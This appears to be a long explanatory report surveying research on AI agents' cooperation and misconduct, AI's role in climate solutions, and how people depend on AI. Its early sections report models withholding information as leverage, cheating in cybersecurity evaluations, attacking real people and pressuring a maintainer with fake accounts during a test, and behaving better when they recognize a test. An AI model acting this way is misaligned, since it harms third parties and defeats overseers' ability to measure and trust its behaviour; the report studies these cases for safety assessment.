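Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at requesting it. o3 did nearly perfectly once it no longer had to share. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such reasoning in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

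The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is less clear than it looks from their scores in the ordinary game, since they did about equally badly when the program made the requests. o3-mini had answered about 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game, so something other than unwillingness may have gone wrong in the automated version, such as trouble handling so many requests at once.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between ability and performance (0.16, where 1 is a perfect match), using scores from a website where people vote on models' replies. But they tested only eight models, all from 2025. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a stronger model can be less helpful than a weaker one, but not how often this happens.

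A small bonus also raised o3's output, which nearly tripled when agents earned $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they shared. Spelling out the best policy raised output by 83%. Developers may find these gains encouraging, but an agent that shares for a bonus is useful without being benevolent.

### Do models that reason more contribute less?

In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot. In one of Affonso's versions, each token a player contributes pays half a token to each of the four players. The group gets back two tokens for every one it puts in, but the contributor gets back only half a token, so a selfish player contributes nothing and takes a share of what others put in.

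Some companies train models to reason at length before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. According to Yadav and colleagues, *Corrupted by reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that such models contributed less in public goods games than other models. Li and Shirado (2025) also found that reasoning models can cooperate less. A similar theory about humans holds that people who stop to think are more likely to notice when selfishness will go unpunished, but the evidence for it is weak.

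Affonso's figures don't show a general effect of reasoning on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 26.5% and 28.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its V3 model, 36.6% against 31.0%. These are averages over all ten cooperation games, so reasoning could still have reduced cooperation in the public goods games.

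The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Seeing more of the past lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two earlier rounds, but in only 21% when it could see 80. Models that could see a long history tended to keep responding to old defections. Removing their step-by-step reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation.

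In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher no matter how much the models could remember. Those models wrote more about the future and less about past injuries. Liu and colleagues also trained one of the poorly performing models to reason about the long term. They trained it on only one game, but its cooperation rose in all four.

### Helping another machine at a loss

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests newer models on helping when the helper must give up some reward. An agent can do its own job for a guaranteed reward, or it can give up reward to look for a danger hidden in another agent's job and warn about it. Suppose the agent gives up 0.35 by skipping its own job and another 0.15 to search for the danger, for a total of 0.50. If a successful warning earns the pair 1.00 and the helper's share is 0.40, the helper ends up 0.10 worse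 off than if it had done its own job, while its partner gains 0.60.

The leading models understood the payoffs almost perfectly but acted on them differently. When helping would leave them worse off, Claude Fable 5 helped 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose slightly and always helped when it would gain slightly. All three were among the most capable models of their time, so differences in ability are an unlikely explanation. In their stated reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

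That result depended on the set-up and was a very poor guide to what Fable 5 would do in a different one. Malenfant had used a scripted partner, so one agent's help was enough for the pair to succeed. In another version, both agents had to make their own choices. Fable 5 then looked for the danger only 56% of the time when looking was free, and 6% of the time when it cost 0.15.

Even a model that always helped other agents might not be good for people. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs learned by themselves to collude, which is cooperation at the customer's expense. Agents that trust and protect one another could also help each other hide mistakes from the people checking their work. A model that cooperates with its user isn't necessarily benevolent either. Affonso also cites Köbis and colleagues (2025), who found in *Delegation to AI increases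 dishonesty* that AI agents went along with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, while people did so 42% of the time.

### Cheating at work

Agents can also break rules to finish long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with ability. AISI infers that training methods have a large influence. When testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. The true rates may be higher than reported because the automated monitor that read the records could have missed some cases.

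Even a clear fall in cheating would be hard to interpret, because developers can study how one model misbehaves and train the next not to do it. Newer models might then cheat less even if greater ability had not improved their values. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare models that differed in ability but had the same safety training. Højmark and colleagues came closer to this by studying o3 during reward training without safety training. As that training went on, the model became more prone to break a promise for the sake of its grader.

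A lower rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee less harm. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect. If a stronger model cheated a tenth as often as a weaker one, but each cheat did 20 times as much damage, it would do twice as much harm overall.

### An attack on real people

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents acted against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says this happened in 10 of 122 runs, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. By these counts, the other models did so in 1 of 79 runs.

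AISI (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often the public version would do this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but it gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models.

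This looks much like the amoralist's behaviour. But asking a model directly about harm also draws its attention to harm, and the question may never come up while an agent is working on a task. Either way, Mythos 5's ability to recognize the harm when asked did not reliably affect what it did.

Serious incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, excluding the AISI test. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and no others of similar or greater severity. In most of those records, however, the model had little opportunity to do such damage. An earlier search of about 141,000 cybersecurity test records in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the four cases but missed the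 fourth.

### When a model recognizes a test

When AISI replayed the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test.

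AI models could appear to behave much better just because they get better at recognizing tests. For example, a model might break the rules in 20% of its real work but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 10%. If a more capable version recognizes 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 2%, even though it still breaks the rules in 20% of its real work. More capable models are likely to be better at spotting tests, so they would tend to look better behaved even if they weren't.

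The opposite error is also possible. A model might attack a simulated person because it has correctly worked out that nobody will get hurt, as a player might in a video game. But testers can't dismiss such cases, because Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

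### Low risk because of limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic judged in a report that its models, as of mid-July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

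If METR is right that the risk was low because the models had limited ability, the low risk doesn't show how more capable models would behave. Greater ability would remove the main source of safety unless the models' values or the safeguards were good enough to replace it. According to the review, the available evidence can't settle whether the models' values are good or bad, so it doesn't establish that the models are becoming kinder.

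METR's judgement also has limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant weaknesses. Its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it builds larger ones. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning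 threshold.

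## Would more intelligence solve the problems people cause?

AI has already solved problems in mathematics and physics that people had failed to solve. Many hopes for AI rest on inventions that a machine could produce without caring about anyone. It could design a cheap battery, for example, because its owner wanted one. Whether such inventions would repair the harm people do depends on what has stopped people from repairing it so far.

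### What Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman expect

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest forecasts. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he expects AI to end ageing within five to ten years and renewable sources to supply all the world's energy by the early 2030s. Cheap energy would then turn seawater into drinking water, and indoor farms and 3D printers would make food and houses plentiful. His earlier essay *Reinventing humanity* predicted that "pollution will vanish".

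Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is more guarded. He considers what millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel prizewinner might achieve in five to ten years. He hopes for cures for most mental illness, much better health in poor countries, and technology that makes slowing climate change far cheaper. He is less confident about reducing poverty than about inventing things, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He sees no strong reason to think AI will promote peace or democracy.

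Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included "fixing the climate" among AI's coming triumphs. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress" and writes that with plenty of both "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. That is a large condition, since poor governance is one reason people still overfish and burn coal.

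### Not knowing and not acting

Some problems persist because nobody knows how to solve them. No treaty or tax would cure Alzheimer's disease until somebody discovered how. With other problems, people know what would work but can't agree on it, won't pay for it or keep putting it off. Overfishing is mostly a problem of this second kind, which is why the head of the FAO's fisheries division blames poor management.

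Many problems take both invention and cooperation to solve. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox survived until the 1970s. Governments had to organize and pay for a worldwide campaign, and two later inventions made that campaign easier: a vaccine that didn't spoil in the heat and a needle that almost anyone could learn to use.

Amodei borrows from economics the idea that more of one input helps little when another is missing. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that lacks data, or time for cells to grow, gains little from more intelligence. A project may also face what he calls "constraints from humans", such as laws, habits and governments. He says regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, for example, even though it works. He expects intelligence to eventually provide ways around many of these limits,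 for instance by making clinical trials cheaper.

### How much AI could cut emissions

Climate change is a good test because solving it takes both inventions and agreement. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. These three sectors produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the cut would equal 12% to 20% of what they emitted in 2023.

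They first judged how AI would change the price, appeal and availability of each clean product, then used the history of similar products to estimate how many people would adopt it. For example, they expect alternatives to meat and dairy to reach 8–14% of the market by 2035 without extra help from AI. With that help, they expect 18–33%, or 27–50% if the alternatives also become as cheap as meat and dairy in every category. These figures are informed guesses about products that don't exist yet.

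AI also uses electricity. Stern and colleagues estimate that all data centres will emit 0.4 to 1.6 Gt a year by 2035. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a newer, lower projection of about 0.35 Gt. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world total.

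If both the IEA's projection and the lowest estimate of savings are right, AI could prevent nine times as many emissions as data centres produce. But the savings will come only if people use AI in particular ways, while the data centres will produce emissions however people use them.

Stern and colleagues also left out rebound effects, in which people respond to greater efficiency by using more. AI itself is an example. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 because people gave them more tasks and harder ones. On the IEA's figures, well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome". Economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year, which might cancel the saving. The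 IEA thinks energy policy and energy technology will matter much more than that growth.

### Which savings need a discovery

Stern and colleagues' estimate has four main parts:

| Source of the saving | Gt a year by 2035 | What AI would do | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running grids better | 1.8 | Forecast supply and demand, and coordinate batteries and vehicles | Grid operators install the systems and share data |
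| Replacing meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Find proteins with better taste and texture, and cut their cost | Shoppers buy them |
| Sharing cars | 0.4 | Match passengers with vehicles | Drivers give up some private trips |
| More electric cars | About 0.2 | Find cheaper batteries and good sites for chargers | Drivers buy the cars, and somebody builds the chargers |

Better grids and shared cars rely mostly on things people already know how to do. Together they account for 2.2 Gt, which is about 69% of the low estimate and 41% of the high one. Most of the rest depends on discoveries about food, which would save nothing if people kept buying beef.

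The savings are also measured against a baseline in which governments carry out their announced climate pledges. Even then, AI would close only about 36% of the gap between that baseline and an ambitious path for the three sectors. A government that abandoned its pledge could cancel some of the gain even if the technology worked.

Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to using AI was a lack of digital skills. They also struggle to get data, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. A more intelligent model might make up for missing skills, but it can't forecast demand on a grid whose operator won't release the figures. Alongside the estimate, Systemiq, the consultancy that worked with Stern, warned that companies may also have little commercial reason to use AI for these purposes unless governments give them one. The World Economic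 Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) likewise doubts that markets alone will bring about these uses of AI.

### A game about preventing a disaster

To study how people pay to avoid a shared disaster, economists use a game in which the players have nothing to discover. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play it. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings, and all the players know the probability.

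Suppose that probability is 90%. If all six pay a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. When the other five pay their shares, the sixth does better by paying too, because paying nothing would leave an expected 4 instead of 20. But when nobody else pays, one player's 40 units aren't enough to save the group, so that player does best to keep them. Both situations are stable, and a brilliant player who understands this may still be unable to make the others pay.

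When people played the original version, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at a 10% risk. Groups were right not to pay at 10%, since keeping everything was worth 36 on average and paying is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%. At 90%, half the groups lost heavily even though every player knew the danger and what it would cost to avoid it.

Huynh and colleagues put six copies of the same model in each group and varied the risk from zero to certainty.

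| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models paid almost the same amount whether the risk was slight or severe, and four paid even when there was no risk, which helped nobody. When asked separately, three of the models could usually say which choice paid better at a given risk, but knowing this hardly affected what they paid. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered cut Claude Haiku's payments at zero risk to almost nothing, but Haiku still paid its full share at a 10% risk.

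A habit of paying one's share could be useful in a real climate negotiation, where people often pay too little, but the habit is fragile. Qwen paid steadily for nine rounds, then usually paid nothing in the last, so its groups missed the target by a single round's payment. All-Gemini groups never missed the target. When Qwen replaced one of the six Gemini players, the groups succeeded in 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini players paid exactly their share and left no margin for one defector.

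The way people choose their agents could make this worse. Everyone in a group faces the same outcome, so whoever pays least always ends up with the most. If people copy whichever agent did best in their own group of six, they will come to prefer the one that pays least. In a simulation of this with a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a larger population that mixed at random, the same process favoured Gemini, the model that paid exactly its fair share. Huynh and colleagues tested one game, in English. They used models of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, so the most capable models may play differently.

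### Committing in advance and finding common ground

Huynh and colleagues note that people do better at this game when they hand their decisions to a program. In the 2022 experiment they cite, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggested that the program works as a commitment, because once it is playing, its owner can't give in to temptation in the ninth round or retaliate against a stingy partner. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs.

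A simple program can do this as well as a more intelligent one, since the benefit comes from nobody being able to change the program. Countries would find that hard to copy. A government that gave its climate policy to an AI system could switch the system off after an election, and preventing that would take a treaty, the kind of agreement that countries lacked in the first place.

AI might help people reach such agreements. Amodei hopes it could help citizens resolve conflicts and find compromises. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Small groups wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. The model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it in response to their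 criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

That is encouraging for disputes in which people misunderstand one another or haven't noticed how much they have in common. But the participants only had to endorse a statement, not close a mine or pay a higher fuel bill. Two countries can agree on a declaration and still each wait for the other to act.

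### When an invention makes agreement unnecessary

Countries struggle to act together, which supports the sceptics who think institutions determine how quickly problems get solved. The IEA reports a similar constraint on the AI industry itself, whose data centres are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and permits. But sceptics can overstate this, because a good enough invention can remove the need for agreement.

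Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 5% of it, or $5. Whether the country will cut a tonne without a treaty depends on the extra cost of the clean alternative:

| Extra cost of avoiding a tonne | Net gain to the world | Net gain to the country |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | −$20 | −$115 |
| $40 | $60 | −$35 |
| $3 | $97 | $2 |
| −$10 (the clean option is cheaper) | $110 | $15 |

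At $40 there is a social dilemma, because the world would gain from the cut but the country would lose by making it alone. At $3 the country gains even if nobody else acts, and at −$10 it would switch even if it didn't believe in climate change. Research that lowers the cost from $40 to $3 therefore makes the cut worthwhile for the country without a treaty. Amodei makes this point when he writes that cheaper technology could end up "rendering many of the objections moot". He makes a similar point about malaria, since a vaccine that people need only once takes much less organizing than treating every infection.

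Solar power shows that this can happen. Colvin (2020) recalls that Kurzweil predicted its success more than a decade before the IEA found it consistently cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries. In 2025 solar contributed more than any other source to the growth in the world's energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). But gas contributed the second most, so the world was still burning more gas despite cheap solar power. Kurzweil's date for a complete switch also looks too early. He says renewable energy doubles every four years. Even at that rate, renewables would supply all energy by 2032 only if they had already supplied a quarter of it in 2024, and they supplied less.

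Part of the delay comes from equipment that already exists. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant but more than the fuel for an old one. Coal mine owners also lose more as cheap alternatives improve, so they have more reason to lobby against them.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air is harder still. A solar farm earns money by selling electricity, but a machine that only removes carbon earns nothing unless somebody agrees to pay for a cleaner atmosphere. With the figures above, a country acting alone would pay for removal only if it cost less than $5 a tonne.

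### The same tools in other hands

Whatever helps people solve a problem may also help the people causing it. A model that improves solar cells can also help an oil company find new fields, and Stern and colleagues did not count uses of that kind. On the shared lake described earlier, a better fish-finder would help an inspector estimate the stock, but without enforced limits it would also help five competing fishers empty the lake sooner. Amodei argues that AI could help dissidents organize but could also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance.

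The Edge's *Amplifiers/Implementers Of Consciously-Directed Human Choices*, a short essay by a recording artist, predicts that machines will amplify what people choose. It argues that people already have powerful computers but still adopt policies against their common interests because of bias, tribal loyalty and unequal power. It says smarter machines might expose bad policies and help people share power more fairly, or might strengthen corporate monopolies instead. Altman himself describes social media feeds as superb at keeping people scrolling, at the expense of what those people want in the long run.

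Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and suggests that general intelligence itself is the danger. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten their own survival. He thinks even an AI with good aims would have the same weakness. His comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because he picks animals that happened to survive when many others without general intelligence died out, and humans are his only example of a species that has it. But he is right that people used their intelligence to build coal engines as well as solar panels.

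A superintelligence might avoid the need for agreement by imposing a solution. Amodei says an AI with good aims wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get things done. It would have to persuade people or wait for them, so some delay would remain however intelligent it was. A machine that didn't wait might cool the planet quickly, as Lovelock expected machines to do for their own survival, but people would have no say in how it did so.

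## How far people and machines depend on each other, and whether that protects people

People would have some say over a powerful machine if it needed them. But most of the available figures measure how much people rely on machines, and those machines might not need people. The figures are therefore weak grounds for the reassurance many people take from how heavily humans and machines already rely on each other.

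### Users and implants

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, adds that 250 million people a week talk or dictate to it. Users also ask it questions they might have typed into a search engine, about a fifth as often as people search on Google.

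The EU's statistics office, Eurostat, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025. About 25% used them for private purposes, 15% for work and 9% for formal education. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified more than a million conversations. Nearly 80% involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and most were unrelated to paid work.

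Giving AI long jobs is better evidence of dependence than occasional use, such as asking for a recipe once a week. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), about a quarter of individual users had given Codex at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the jobs would take, and the number of individual users was still small.

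Far fewer people have machines inside their bodies. By July 2022, surgeons worldwide had fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, according to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. A survey of 61 countries by Harry Mond and Alessandro Proclemer counted about a million pacemakers fitted in 2009, including replacements. Andres Lozano and colleagues estimated that about 160,000 people had received deep brain stimulators by 2019, mostly for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes implants that let paralysed people control a computer by thought. It had 21 trial participants in January 2026.

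| Kind of link | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People using ChatGPT each week | 1.2 billion | November 2026 |
| Cochlear implants fitted so far | Over 1 million | July 2022 |
| Pacemakers fitted in one year | About 1 million | 2009 |
| People given deep brain stimulators | About 160,000 | 2019 |
| People in Neuralink's trials | 21 | January 2026 |

The people most dependent on a machine are probably some of those with pacemakers, who could die if the device failed. But pacemakers don't form plans, and the machines that might are nearly all outside the body, where people can stop using them.

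### AI's share of the work at AI companies

The companies that build AI rely on it more than most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, although engineers had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. AI use has also spread well beyond these companies. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, AI agents opened over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

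These percentages don't measure how much people could get done without AI. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

Research is changing in the same way, but more slowly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

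For now, AI agents create a lot of work for the people who check them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully reach the firms' output. Anthropic has also found that human review slows the company down.

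The need for human reviewers may not protect people for long, because a company that is waiting for its reviewers has a reason to need fewer of them. An automated reviewer already reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, and the company estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

### Skill, memory and speech

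Working with AI can weaken the skills people would need to manage without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it afterwards.

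That is a fall of about a fifth, and the true difference plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the study did not assign patients at random, and critics point out that the mix of patients and the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

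A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library, and the others scored 67%. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. Developers who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it do the work, which fits Clark's view that people need good habits for sharing their thinking with AI.

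In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded brain activity from their scalps. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing.

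The experiment did not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although many headlines took it to mean that. It is better evidence of reduced effort among the users than of lost ability. People seldom remember sentences they didn't compose, and anyone would expect less brain activity during an easier task. Miloš Stanković and colleagues later criticized the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

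AI may also be changing how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development first identified words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits human writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They then searched transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Speakers began using these words more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. ChatGPT may have helped write scripts for some of the talks, but that is less likely for conversational podcasts.

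Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) checked this in 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their near-synonyms showed no consistent trend. They could not tell whether AI had caused the change, because language changes anyway and ChatGPT may have picked up words that were already becoming popular. If AI was the cause, the speakers probably didn't notice its influence.

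### Do people and machines work better together?

If people reliably improved a machine's work, the machine would have a lasting reason to keep them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI improved results where people had been better at the task, but adding people made results worse where AI had been better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

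As a machine becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34 on average, and the machine is right on 27 of those and the person on 7. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the team gets 80% right, which is worse than the machine alone. For the team to beat the machine, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. If the machine improves to 99%, that threshold rises to about 98%.

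The experiments in that analysis used systems that are now obsolete. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test built from 5,000 medical conversations, doctors who could see answers from the company's September 2024 models wrote better ones, but doctors who could see answers from its April 2025 models didn't improve on them. The test scored written answers against other doctors' criteria, so it didn't measure what doctors add by examining a patient.

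Anthropic tested whether models could suggest better next steps than its own researchers. It collected 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed models the work up to that point. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So the models were good at catching mistakes but would have made many good decisions worse. A researcher and a model together could do better than either alone, provided somebody could tell the two situations apart without knowing how the work would turn out.

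Once someone has set the goal, people may have little left to add. Anthropic describes a safety problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

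On present evidence, people have a real but shrinking role, mostly in choosing goals and judging results. Because they have to live with the results, they have a good reason to keep that role even if a machine becomes better at it. But a machine that cared only about the results would not share that reason.

### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026, users suddenly lost access to two leading AI models. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive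 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to measure how much programmers needed the stronger model. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Their pull request descriptions showed which model had helped. During the suspension, Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, and about three quarters listed Opus 4.8.

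The switch made little difference to their work. The share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +4.3 points. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by about 11 points on a standard coding test, but Hua suspects that developers mostly gave it jobs the older model could already do.

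Merging is a crude measure. About 93% of these developers' requests were already being merged before the release, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. In a sample Hua examined, the person who opened the request also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge shows that that person was satisfied but not that the code was good. The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly long enough to become dependent on it.

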